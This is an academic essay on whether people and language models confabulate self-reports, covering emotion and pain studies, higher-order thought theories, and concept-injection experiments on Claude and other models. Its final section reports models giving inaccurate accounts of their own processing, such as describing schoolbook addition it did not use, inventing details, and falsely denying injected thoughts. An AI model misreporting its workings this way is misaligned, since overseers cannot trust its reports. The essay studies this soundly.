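Emotions are partly like sensations and partly like attitudes. A frightened woman feels her heart pound, but she also takes something to be dangerous, which is more like a judgment. She can be wrong about what is causing her emotion, which emotion it is, or whether she is feeling one at all.

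Schachter and Singer (1962), in *Cognitive, social, and physiological determinants of emotional state*, proposed that people work out which emotion they are feeling from their situation. They gave 184 male students an injection that they described as a vitamin supplement. Some students got salt water, and the rest got epinephrine (adrenaline), which causes a pounding heart and shaky hands. The researchers warned some of the epinephrine group about the real effects, told others nothing, and described the wrong effects to the rest. Each student then waited with an accomplice, who either played with paper airplanes or acted angry about an insulting questionnaire. Schachter and Singer predicted that students who couldn't explain their pounding hearts would come to feel the accomplice's mood.

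The students rated how happy and how irritated they felt, and the researchers subtracted irritation from happiness. With the playful accomplice, the uninformed students scored 1.78 and the informed ones 0.98. But students who had received only salt water scored 1.61, which was not reliably lower than 1.78. With the angry accomplice, the uninformed students scored 1.39 and the informed ones 1.91, so even the supposedly angry students said they were more happy than irritated. Schachter and Singer suggested that the students didn't want to admit irritation because they were earning extra points on an exam, in which case those reports were insincere.

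Later experiments didn't support the theory. Marshall and Zimbardo (1979), in *Affective consequences of inadequately explained physiological arousal*, found that unexplained epinephrine didn't make people happier around a cheerful accomplice. Maslach (1979), in *Negative emotional biasing of unexplained arousal*, produced arousal by hypnosis and found that people tended to feel bad whatever mood the accomplice was in. Reisenzein (1983), reviewing the evidence in *The Schachter theory of emotion*, found adequate support for only one of the theory's main claims, that arousal from another source can make an emotion stronger when people wrongly attribute it to the emotional situation.

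That claim is about causes. A man who has just run upstairs and is furious at a rude email may not realize that the run is partly why he is so angry, but he is still right that he is angry.

Even if the original experiment had worked perfectly, it wouldn't have shown that people mistake one emotion for another. According to Schachter and Singer, an emotion consists of arousal plus the person's interpretation of it. On this view, a student who takes his pounding heart for anger becomes angry, so his report is true. He could be wrong only if he were already in some other emotional state before he interpreted his arousal, which their theory denies.

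There is better evidence that people can be wrong about whether they feel an emotion. In *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles*, Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson (1979) studied people who reported little anxiety but scored high on defensiveness. While completing emotionally loaded phrases, these people responded more slowly and had faster heart rates and more muscle tension than other people who reported little anxiety. They may have been anxious without admitting it to themselves. But a racing heart may be a sign of effort, and someone whose anxiety is unconscious could still be right that he feels calm.

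People are often wrong about the causes of their emotions. They are probably also sometimes wrong about which emotion they have, especially when two emotions differ mainly in the judgment involved, as envy and resentment do. Carruthers would predict roughly this, because the felt part of an emotion is like a sensation and the rest is like an attitude.

### Why sensations are harder to check

None of these cases shows a healthy person confabulating a current sensation. Healthy people may still do so undetected, because experimenters are much better at catching false reports about causes than about sensations.

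Because Nisbett and Wilson controlled who heard the power saw, they could check students' reports of its effect without relying on introspection. An experimenter who studies pain can randomly vary the temperature of the metal plate, but she can't set how much it hurts, which also depends on the person's nerves, attention, fear and expectations. The obvious way to find out how much it hurts is to ask the person, but she is trying to test whether such reports are accurate.

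Checking a pain report against a brain scan still relies on reports. Researchers trust the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity, largely because it predicts how much pain people report. If someone reports no pain while her signature response is high, either the report or the signature could be misleading. Researchers who always sided with the signature would be using other people's reports to overrule hers.

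Suppose the experiments so far would have exposed confabulated sensations with probability *d* if they were common, and had no chance of exposing them if they never occurred. Finding none should then multiply the odds that they are common by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.9, even odds fall to 1 to 10. If *d* is 0.1, they fall only to 9 to 10, and the absence of a proven case is very weak evidence that confabulated sensations are not common.

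The same problem affects attitudes, because experimenters can't assign a student her present opinion of tuition fees any more than they can assign her an itch. The clear mistakes were about causes and past attitudes, which experimenters can check. So the difference that seems to support Carruthers, false reports about attitudes but none about sensations, may come partly from comparing past attitudes with present sensations.

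### Comparing reports with performance and physiology

Researchers can test whether a report depends on a sensation without measuring the sensation directly. They can vary the stimulus and see whether the reports follow it in ways that the participant couldn't predict from any theory. In the Prodicaine study, the plate was at 46.5, 47 or 47.5 °C, and average pain ratings were 0.129, 0.148 and 0.191, respectively. A participant who relied on her beliefs about the cream might give lower ratings for the treated skin, but she couldn't work out from those beliefs which trials were half a degree hotter.

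Nisbett and Wilson's own test was whether people's reports were more accurate than an observer's guesses, and reports about causes often weren't. An observer who knew about the cream but couldn't feel the heat presumably couldn't rank the temperatures, so pain reports seem to pass the test. Expectations may still raise or lower the ratings, but people aren't making up the whole report.

Researchers can also check some surprising reports against brain activity. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers* (2023), people looked for faint striped patterns in visual noise. Half the trials had no pattern, but people thought on average that only 14 percent were empty. On 36 percent of the empty trials, they were confident they had seen a pattern.

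These people were probably right about how the screen looked to them, even though they reported a pattern that wasn't there. They don't seem to have inferred the pattern from an assumption that there usually was one, because cues that led them to expect a particular tilt didn't determine which tilt they falsely reported. The scans also showed activity in early visual cortex that was specific to the false percepts, in different layers from the activity that went with the cues.

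Performance can help separate what people see from what they infer. In *Letters Lost*, researchers showed people three letters off to one side, where neighboring shapes interfere with each other. When all three letters were the same, ten people asked to name the middle one were almost always right. Another 25 people could name and draw whatever they saw, and most reported only two letters. The first group knew there was a middle letter, so they could have answered correctly without seeing three. In *Capturing appearance reveals illusory letters in visual crowding*, Sayim, Koechli and Melnik (2025) also point out that telling people to report letters limits their answers. Some apparent confabulation may therefore come from the question, as it probably did when Mack's participants had to enter letters from an empty screen.

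Anton's syndrome shows that checks of this kind can catch a false report of seeing. The 83-year-old woman's collisions and her damaged visual cortex both contradicted her claim that she could see. If healthy people often claimed to see things when they had no visual experience at all, their behavior would regularly contradict their reports too. For false reports this extreme, *d* is probably high, so the lack of known cases in healthy people is good evidence that healthy people rarely make them.

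For small errors, *d* is much lower. Someone who rates a pain 4 out of 10 when it is really a 5 won't walk into anything, and neither will someone who thinks the edge of her visual field is sharper than it is. It might help to study choices as well as ratings. Researchers could repeatedly let people with the sham cream choose between heat on the treated skin and slightly weaker heat elsewhere. If the cream changes only what they say, they should gradually start to prefer the weaker heat, while still rating the heat on the treated skin as less painful.

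## Whether non-inferential higher-order thoughts survive for perceptual states

The experiments give strong evidence that people infer the causes of their behavior, weaker evidence that they infer their attitudes, and very little evidence that they infer their current sensations. How much this evidence counts against Rosenthal's theory depends on which reading of "non-inferential" the theory requires.

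### Made-up causes

The shopper's higher-order thought is that she feels something smooth, not that the feeling made her choose the pair. If she is wrong about why she chose it, her mistake is in a thought that the theory doesn't need.

Her false belief about the cause can even be conscious. Rosenthal requires only the further thought that she believes she chose the pair for its knit. That thought is true, because she does believe it.

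Explanations of behavior often include claims about attitudes, though. The split-brain patient who said he got up because he wanted a Coke was claiming both that he had a desire and that it caused him to get up. Carruthers suggests in *Conscious experience versus conscious thought* that the shoppers did something similar. A bias to the right made them look longer at the right-most pair, and they explained this by supposing that they believed it was the softest. On his account, this supposition led to both their choice and what they said about it.

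That is possible, but a shopper who has just picked a pair as the best may well believe that it is the softest. If so, she is wrong only about why she chose it. The same doubt applies to Rosenthal and Weisberg's use of the study as evidence that people are conscious of being in states they aren't in.

### How the readings apply to sensations and attitudes

The three readings of "non-inferential" give different results:

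| Reading | Thoughts about sensations | Thoughts about attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| No noticed inference | Meet the condition | Meet the condition, even if confabulated |
| No interpretation | Meet it if people recognize sensations from the percept alone | Mostly fail it, if Carruthers is right |
| No computation | Fail | Fail |

Confabulated attitudes meet the first condition because people who confabulate usually don't notice that they are interpreting themselves. A patient who says "I dunno" and then guesses would fail it, but only because he notices that he is guessing.

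On the second reading, thoughts about sensations probably count as non-inferential, since people seem to recognize most sensations from the percept alone. The case is weaker for thoughts about whether one is seeing something or imagining it.

No higher-order thought would satisfy the third reading, so it isn't much use to either side. The dispute is therefore about whether unnoticed interpretation matters.

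### Why Rosenthal requires only that the thought seem direct

Suppose two women are angry and both think that they are. One woman's thought comes directly from her anger, while the other unconsciously inferred hers from her clenched jaw. Neither notices any inference, so neither can tell how her thought arose. For Rosenthal, a state is conscious because of how the person's mental life appears to her. That difference doesn't change how the women's mental lives appear to them, so he counts both as consciously angry.

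Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, adds that we can never tell from appearances how they are related to the things that appear. He finds no other evidence that our awareness of our own states is direct. A theory that required this awareness to actually be direct would assume something nobody has established.

Carruthers agrees that introspection can show at most that we made no *conscious* inference. But he concludes that we can't be certain we ever consciously judge or want anything, since every such self-attribution may rest on an unconscious inference.

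Rosenthal and Carruthers defend different parts of common sense. Most people would say that they consciously make judgments and decisions, and that someone who works out from her own behavior that she is angry isn't thereby consciously angry. These two beliefs conflict if people always interpret their attitudes without noticing. Rosenthal keeps the first belief by applying the second only to inferences that people notice. Carruthers doesn't restrict the second belief in this way, so he gives up the belief that people consciously make judgments and decisions.

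### Whether the condition is too easy to meet

If an inference matters only when it is noticed, hiding it should be able to make a state conscious. The philosopher Jesse Mulder imagines a man who believes he is angry because his therapist told him so. A neuroscientist then erases every trace of how he came to believe it, and the thought now seems direct to him. In *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists*, Berger accepts that the man would then be consciously angry. He argues that anyone who doubts this has probably failed to imagine having no sense of any evidence.

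Ned Block makes the objection without a neuroscientist, by imagining someone who simply forgets where her thought came from. He finds it implausible that forgetting could make a state conscious. According to Berger, Rosenthal replies that the thought would still seem to her to be based on something. This is a good reply, because a person can forget who told her that a colleague was leaving and still be aware that somebody did.

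Mulder's case is harder to answer, especially if it involves pain. Suppose a footballer has cracked a rib but is too absorbed in the match to feel it. A doctor points out that he winces whenever he turns, and convinces him that he must be in pain without noticing. If a neuroscientist then erased his memory of the conversation but left the belief, Rosenthal would have to say that the rib now consciously hurts. It's hard to believe that erasing the memory would be enough to make it hurt.

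Berger's explanation of the condition might avoid such results. He says that a thought seems direct if the person has no mental representation of what led to it, such as a memory of the therapist's remark, and he appears to include unconscious representations. Taken literally, this is stricter than Rosenthal's requirement. The man who unconsciously registers the spring in his step, and therefore thinks he is cheerful, represents what led to his thought, so his cheerfulness wouldn't be conscious. Confabulated attitudes would often fail the condition too, because the mindreading system arrives at them from representations of behavior. But Berger probably means that the person must not represent the evidence *as* the source of her thought, in which case the condition is as easy to meet as before.

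Neither version helps much with the footballer, whose evidence has been erased. A higher-order theorist could avoid the problem by requiring the pain itself to cause the thought without any interpretation. This would rule out the footballer's case, but if Carruthers is right, it would also rule out most thoughts about attitudes.

### Thoughts that a question produces

The experiments record people's answers to questions. The thoughts that make states conscious are mostly unspoken, and an answer may express a new thought that the question prompted.

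A woman absorbed in a novel may not notice the chair pressing against her back until someone asks about it. Her report is then accurate, but it doesn't show that she had a thought about the pressure a minute earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of higher-order thought theory on which much of experience becomes conscious this way, bit by bit, as something prompts a higher-order thought about it.

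Confabulated answers can be equally poor evidence of what someone thought earlier. When the shopper judged one pair the best, she may have had a direct thought that she was doing so. If the judgment and that thought had both faded by the time the assistant asked, she would have had to interpret herself to answer.

Carruthers rejects this defense because working memory generally lasts longer than the delay before people explain themselves. Experimenters can ask people to explain a choice immediately, and the split-brain patient gave his explanation while he was still getting up. His point about timing is reasonable, but these people probably had no relevant thought to find. The half of the patient's brain that controls speech hadn't decided to obey the instruction, and no shopper is likely to have thought "I'll take the one on the right." So neither case shows people failing to notice a thought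 they still had in mind.

Delay matters less for a sensation that is still there. If the assistant asks whether the stocking feels smooth, the shopper can attend to her fingers and form a new thought about the feeling. This thought can come directly from the same feeling, even if it is not the thought that first made the feeling conscious.

People can also express a thought without having a thought about it. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon found that people who talk aloud while solving a problem give a fairly reliable picture of their reasoning. But experimenters have to discourage them from reporting on their thoughts, because those reports are unreliable. Carruthers explains that speech can express the reasoning directly. Someone doing a sum can say "carry the two" without thinking that she is thinking it, so the accuracy of what she says is no evidence that she has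 access to her thoughts.

Rosenthal thinks speech and higher-order thought are more closely connected. Whenever it is appropriate to say "It's raining", it is about as appropriate to say "I think it's raining". Once people have learned to talk about thoughts, they move between the two kinds of statement so easily that expressing a thought brings a higher-order thought with it. He says the same often happens when someone is only inclined to speak.

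This argument doesn't quite prove that the higher-order thought occurs. Someone who could as easily have said "I think it's raining" must be able to form the thought that she thinks so, but she might not have formed it. Her belief would then be conscious only on the dispositional theory that Carruthers used to defend. Still, she can move from "It's raining" to "I think it's raining" without observing her own behavior. This move is much like the inference from the world to the mind that Byrne defends, and it lets people know at least some of their beliefs without interpretation. It works less well for decisions, since someone can say "I'll stop smoking" without having decided to stop.

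Rosenthal says this argument is irrelevant to sensations, and he explains our thoughts about them differently. To deal with its surroundings, a creature has to register which sights go with which sounds, and which pains go with the sight of their causes. He argues that this requires thoughts about what its senses are receiving, and that these are higher-order thoughts. Infants and animals can therefore have conscious sensations, though any thoughts they have are probably never conscious.

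If he is right, infants have the thoughts that make sensations conscious long before they can explain themselves. Adults' confabulated explanations would then reveal little about how people come to have those thoughts. But matching sights with sounds may not require thoughts about one's own mind. An infant who hears a rattle and looks toward it may only be connecting a noise with a toy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about Rosenthal's claim that learning new concepts changes how wine tastes to us. "Oaky" describes the wine, so someone who learns to use the word hasn't necessarily learned to think about her experience.

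### A theory for perception only

If people can recognize sensations, but not attitudes, without interpretation, a higher-order theorist can keep the stricter condition and accept that most attitudes are never conscious. On this restricted theory, the shopper consciously feels the knit and may consciously hear herself think "this is the nicest," but her judgment that the pair is the best isn't conscious.

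Carruthers proposed a theory of this kind while he still held a higher-order view. He argued that an experience of red is conscious because it is available to a system that can judge directly that one is experiencing red. He could also imagine a similar mechanism for attitudes. The brain might label each thought as a belief or a desire, and a simple process might go from a belief that it is raining to the thought that one is judging that it is raining. This is coherent, but he thought confabulation made it unlikely that our brains work this way. He was probably too confident, since most of the evidence of confabulation concerns past attitudes and the causes of behavior.

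Carruthers allowed for a limited kind of conscious thinking in inner speech. Someone who says "The door is open" to himself may be judging that it is open, wondering whether it is, or supposing it for the sake of argument. An angry tone might suggest a command to close it, but he would have to interpret the tone too. Carruthers concluded that if inner speech is part of thinking and doesn't merely express it, we may be conscious of what we are thinking, such as that the door is open, but not of whether we are judging, wondering or supposing it.

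One argument for the restricted theory is that experiences and thoughts don't need the same explanation. The hard thing to explain about seeing red is what it is like. Carruthers holds that thoughts aren't like anything in this sense, apart from the images and feelings that come with them. For thoughts, we need to explain why we seem to know them directly, and unnoticed interpretation would explain that. He points out that the philosopher Robert Kirk also explains experiences and thoughts separately, though Kirk uses higher-order awareness to explain conscious thought, not conscious experience.

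Charles Siewert, another philosopher, objects that thinking has a feel of its own even without images. He says that as our thoughts move from one topic to another, different parts of the world come into focus. Carruthers replies that this is a change in how the world appears to us and doesn't show that the thinking itself feels like anything.

The restricted theory also fits a plausible account of why people can think about mental states. People are very good at explaining one another's behavior, which requires access to what they see and hear. Carruthers argues that if the ability had developed for monitoring their own reasoning, they should be good at spotting and fixing their own mistakes, but they are notoriously bad at it. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues, by contrast, that finding a mistake in a long chain of reasoning requires thoughts about the individual steps. Rosenthal and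 Weisberg answer that one thought might expose an error in another without any thought about either. If so, our ability to correct our reasoning is a weaker reason to expect direct access to our judgments.

### Costs of the restricted theory

The restricted theory loses the simplicity of a single account. Rosenthal starts from the observation that a state isn't conscious if the person is unaware of being in it, which seems just as true of a belief as of a pain. Carruthers replies that "conscious" can mean the same thing in both cases even if different things need explaining.

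More seriously, the theory loses some of its best examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main motivation for higher-order theories is the belief that most kinds of mental state can be either conscious or unconscious. Unconscious beliefs and desires are the least controversial examples. If judgments are never conscious, they can't illustrate the difference between conscious and unconscious states. The theory's defenders then have to rely more on cases such as blindsight and absent-minded driving, which its opponents explain in other ways.

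Perceptual judgments make it unclear where the restriction applies. The visitor to the wax museum can see a figure as a guard without judging that it is one, so a defender of the theory could hold that only the way things look is conscious. But then a driver who sees a child in the road doesn't consciously judge that a child is there, which is hard to accept. The defender could instead count that judgment as conscious because it comes with the percept, as Carruthers does. Some judgments would then be conscious, and the defender would have to explain why "there is a child in the road" is one of them when "she is about to run" may not be. The difference would be whether a judgment is part of perception or goes beyond it, which is probably a matter of degree.

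Restricting the theory to perception also makes it easier to do without higher-order thoughts altogether. By 2017, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers himself had given up every form of higher-order theory for a first-order one. First-order theories explain consciousness without any awareness of one's own states. Roughly, they hold that a percept is conscious because it represents the world in fine detail and is available for thought and action. Carruthers answered his own earlier arguments against such theories, though he still preferred his old dispositional theory to Rosenthal's.

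If a first-order theory is right, confabulation has no bearing on whether sensations are conscious. People who regularly made up their reports of what they felt could still have conscious feelings but be bad at describing them.

Rosenthal and Weisberg object that people perceive things subliminally, so perceiving something isn't enough for the perception to be conscious. Fred Dretske, who defended a first-order theory, proposed that a perception is conscious only if the person can cite it as a reason for doing something. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that the person has to be aware of the perception to cite it, which brings back the higher-order view. This reply works against Dretske's proposal, but less well against the idea that the brain makes conscious percepts widely available, because a percept can be available for planning and reasoning whether or not the person ever cites it.

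### Experiences without a matching sensation

Even if people don't usually infer their sensations, higher-order theorists must explain what happens when someone thinks she has a sensation she doesn't have. Lane and Liang argue in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* (2008) that Rosenthal has no good answer. They focus on cases where a person seems to have a conscious experience but there is good reason to think the matching sensory state doesn't exist.

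They don't rely on the stockings, because those shoppers may only have formed beliefs, or on the dental patient, who may have misnamed his fear and the vibration of the drill. They use three other cases:

- A patient with Anton's syndrome had visual hallucinations during alcohol withdrawal and believed that his sight had returned.
- Some people who were born deaf and develop schizophrenia report hearing voices, with a particular pitch, loudness or accent.
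- Some people who have lost a hand feel it painfully clenched. When they put their other hand in a box with a mirror, the missing hand seems to reappear. Six out of ten then felt it move, and four could unclench it and relieve the pain.

Lane and Liang distinguish two versions of Rosenthal's theory. On the first, a conscious experience requires both a sensory state and a thought about it, so these people shouldn't have the experiences they report. On the second, the thought alone is enough, which allows for the experiences but doesn't explain why these people have them and others don't. Most blind people know that they are blind, and wishful thinking doesn't make deaf people hear. Using whichever version fits the case would be ad hoc and, they argue, impossible to test.

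They also contrast their cases with the wine tasters Rosenthal uses to support the theory, who notice new flavors after learning new concepts. The deaf patients hear voices even though they don't believe they can hear, and the phantom hand moves even though its owner knows it is gone. In these cases, the experience doesn't seem to follow from the person's beliefs.

These cases aren't confabulated reports in the sense used here, although Lane and Liang call them "radical confabulation". A blind man who hallucinates a window is right that he seems to see one, though he is wrong about the window and perhaps about his eyesight.

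The most promising reply is that these people do have sensory states that arise without the usual input. Someone who loses his sight or his hand doesn't necessarily lose all the brain activity that accompanied seeing or feeling. When people in the earlier experiment falsely saw striped patterns in visual noise, their early visual cortex showed activity specific to what they reported. A higher-order thought could be about a state like that.

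Lane and Liang anticipate this reply. They say most clinical neurologists think Anton's syndrome damages the areas needed for visual imagery as well as sight. But at least one patient who denied being blind could still form visual images. They also point out that Rosenthal defines sensory qualities by their role in perception, so a state that has never played such a role shouldn't count. This might exclude the voices reported by people born deaf, but it doesn't exclude the experiences of people who used to see or have the hand. Lane and Liang admit it isn't clear what deaf patients mean by signs that translators render as "heard" or "voices". None of the three cases clearly involves an experience without a sensory state.

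Rosenthal doesn't need this reply, because he accepts that the higher-order thought can be enough without the sensation. If the shopper with numb fingers thought she felt a smooth knit, and noticed no inference, it would be just like feeling one for her. She would be right about how things seemed to her and wrong only in thinking that she had the sensation. She couldn't tell the confabulated sensation from a real one by introspection, though she might still fail to find a snag with her fingers.

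That is difficult to accept for pain. Block objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that merely thinking one is in pain shouldn't be as awful as being in pain, or matter to a person in all the same ways. If the dental patient suffered, it seems more likely that his expectations caused real pain than that his suffering consisted only of a thought.

The philosopher Rocco Gennaro avoids this problem by requiring both the thought and the state it is about. In his view, the shopper with numb fingers has a false thought but no conscious feeling of the knit. His version fits the restricted theory better than Rosenthal's, because people can't recognize a sensation from a percept that doesn't exist. It is also easier to test, at least in principle, because a person with a vivid visual experience and no visual activity anywhere in her brain would refute it.

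## Whether language models' self-reports divide at the same place

Language models are neural networks that have learned to continue text, and they readily describe themselves. A model may say that it chose a word for its sound, that it prefers safe bets, or that it is thinking about bread. It could produce all of these answers without access to anything inside it, because the text it learned from is full of people describing their own minds. Even if it makes little sense to call a model sincere, we can still ask whether its report comes from what it describes. This distinguishes a grounded report from a confabulated one.

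Models have one great advantage over people as subjects. Experimenters can't directly set how much something hurts a person, but they can change a model's internal state, ask the model about it, and then run the same model on the same text without the change.

### Causes, attitudes and present contents in a model

For a model, the cause of an answer is whatever led to it, such as a phrase in the question or a step in the network's calculation. The nearest thing to an attitude is a learned disposition or preference, such as a tendency to choose the riskier of two gambles. The match is loose because training stores a disposition in the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. A disposition is therefore more like a belief that someone isn't currently thinking about than like the active judgments and decisions that Carruthers and his critics disagree about.

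In a language model, the closest counterpart to a present mental content, such as a current sensation, is a pattern that is active in the network while the model produces its report. As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular concepts, such as bread or France.

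A person can think about bread without seeing or smelling any, and an active pattern for bread in a language model seems closer to that kind of thinking than to a smell. The pattern isn't necessarily a sensation, and finding it doesn't show whether the model feels anything. If models report such patterns correctly, that gives some support to the distinction Nisbett and Wilson drew, because their "contents" include whatever a person is attending to or imagining. It is much weaker evidence on whether Carruthers is right to separate sensations from attitudes.

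### Reports about what produced an answer

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". It had no way of reading aloud, and the version they used didn't draft and revise before answering. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that Gemini was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

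In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a more precise mismatch when they traced how one of the company's Claude models added two numbers. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

The model's explanation looks very much like the shoppers' explanations, which rested on what seemed a plausible cause. The training text must contain many explanations of the schoolbook method, and presumably no description of the method the network developed. An observer who knew only that the model had added two numbers would have given the same explanation.

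A model can also get a fact about its own workings right by interpreting its behavior. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. When they had set it low, Gemini answered that it was probably low, because its recent answers had been consistent and showed little creativity. They count this as a minimal kind of introspection, since the setting led to the report. But it did so through the text, and anyone who read the same text could have drawn the same conclusion, so the self-attribution is interpretive in Carruthers's terms.

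An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) seems to show that models can do better than this. They trained two OpenAI models to make choices according to randomly generated weights, which determined how much each feature of an option counted. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which uses the same set-up, gives the example of choosing washing machines for Gregor Samsa, a Kafka character. The training examples show which machine he picks but never state how much he cares about noise or price. When Plunkett and colleagues asked for the weights, the models reported them accurately without seeing any of their earlier choices.

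Because the weights were random, a theory of what people usually want in a washing machine would not have helped the models report them. The experiment therefore rules out the mechanism Nisbett and Wilson proposed, at least as the whole explanation. But it is doubtful that the models were reporting causes. Their accurate weights may show only that they knew their preferences, as with the people who chose between homes in the study by Morris and colleagues. Plunkett and colleagues allow that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge of this kind instead of monitoring their choices as they made them.

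### Reports about learned preferences

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the same ability for simpler dispositions. For example, models they had trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they choose between lotteries.

These reports can fail to match the dispositions they describe. Atkinson and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights to choose for a hundred fictitious characters. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices already followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (about 0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

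To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another. In the later version, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network than before. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. In a second experiment that supports this, a smaller model couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

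They also compared which parts of the network contributed to choosing and which contributed to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of contributions have the same pattern, models that reported accurately averaged 0.34 and those that reported inaccurately averaged 0.08. So the accurate models seem to have used some of the same stored information for both tasks. Similar evidence from people, if anyone could collect it, would settle the dispute about the students who wrote essays on tuition fees.

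### Concept injection

For present contents, the main evidence comes from a method called concept injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it on nine Claude models. It works like this:

1. The researcher asks a model to talk about bread and records its activations just before it answers. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average, which leaves a pattern that stands for bread.
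2. In a new conversation, he explains that he can plant thoughts in the model's activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. As the model reads the question and writes its answer, he adds the bread pattern to the activations in one layer. The text of the question stays the same.
4. He compares the answers with those from runs in which he added nothing.

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought, did so before mentioning the word, and identified the thought correctly. The requirement about order excludes a model that notices it is writing about bread and infers that someone must have planted the idea. That model would be interpreting its own behavior, as with the guess about sampling temperature.

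Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, which is still far below the 20 percent success rate.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. A model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In another version, Lindsey therefore told the model to pick a concept and talk about it if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread either way, but the success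 rate was still 18 percent.

In these results, a model's report of an injected concept is strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is almost no evidence against one. Suppose that researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and that a model detects one injection in five and never gives a false alarm. Its yes answers are then always correct, but a no lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 44 percent.

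Some denials were plainly wrong. After Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, one model said that there was no injected thought, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". This is a little like blindsight, in which people report not seeing things that still influence their responses.

Explaining the set-up to the model also seems to have helped. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had registered the injected concept.

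### Correct reports with invented details and reasons

Correct reports of injected concepts often included details that nobody can check. In one, the model identified constellations and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly". In another, it described an injected pattern for text in capital letters as overly intense. Lindsey suspects that the models made up many such details, perhaps because the question primed them for something strange. His experiment supports these answers only on whether something was there and what it was about.

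A single answer can therefore be partly grounded and partly confabulated. This may happen in people too. Someone who reports a dull ache behind the left eye that comes in waves may be right about the ache but confabulating the detail that it comes in waves.

Models also sometimes report injected thoughts when there are none. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests did so quite often, and one of them named apples and elephants more than anything else. These are the clearest examples of a model apparently confabulating present contents.

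Lindsey's most revealing experiment concerns an intention. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologized and called the word an accident. It apologized much less often if he had also added the pattern for bread to its activations on the text before the answer. When it accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern for a different concept, or adding the one for bread after the answer, didn't have the same effect.

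The model's answer seems to have depended on whether its earlier activations contained the word, which is a kind of access to what was present. But it had no access to how the word got there. Fried's patients were in a similar position when they felt an urge to move because a surgeon was stimulating their brains. They were presumably right about the urge but could easily have given a false reason for it.

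### Injections that are over by the time of the question

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while the open model Qwen processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The words of the first exchange were fixed in advance, so the only trace of the concept was in the stored activations from that exchange.

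By default, the injection raised the probability that the model would answer yes only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the injection raised that probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. When they gave the model a list of nine concepts, it could often pick the right one under some wordings. With the best wording, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89 percent of cases, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

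The model seems to have registered much more than it reported. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues worked out what it would have answered if its processing had stopped at each layer. After an injection, the probability of a yes approached 100 percent a few layers before the end, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. So a model's denial may not mean that the information was missing.

There are two reasons for caution. Injections also moved the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. And the document doesn't affect every model the same way, since it lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent in a larger model from another company.

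In some conditions, researchers told the model in the question that they had retrained its weights, when they had actually altered its activations. The model did no worse with this false description. It could apparently detect that a concept had become prominent, but not what had caused the change.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. They showed three open models ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The models had to identify the word where the injection occurred or answer "none". On average, the models located between 44 and 66 percent of the injections, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten positions. These rates overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier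 trials.

Two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, affected the models' reports. Heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, affected whether the model reported an injection at all. One or two router heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, the models tended to name that word instead. Resetting the gate heads to their state without an injection made the models mostly answer "none", even if the router heads still had the location. These interventions provide much better evidence than a correct answer alone because they show part of the path from the injected pattern to the report.

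### When the question changes the answer

Researchers often ask models to rate their states numerically, much as doctors ask patients to rate their pain. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight open models over 100 conversations each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with measurements of the model's activations. For happiness, they measured activations along the direction that separates responses written in a happy character from responses written in a sad one.

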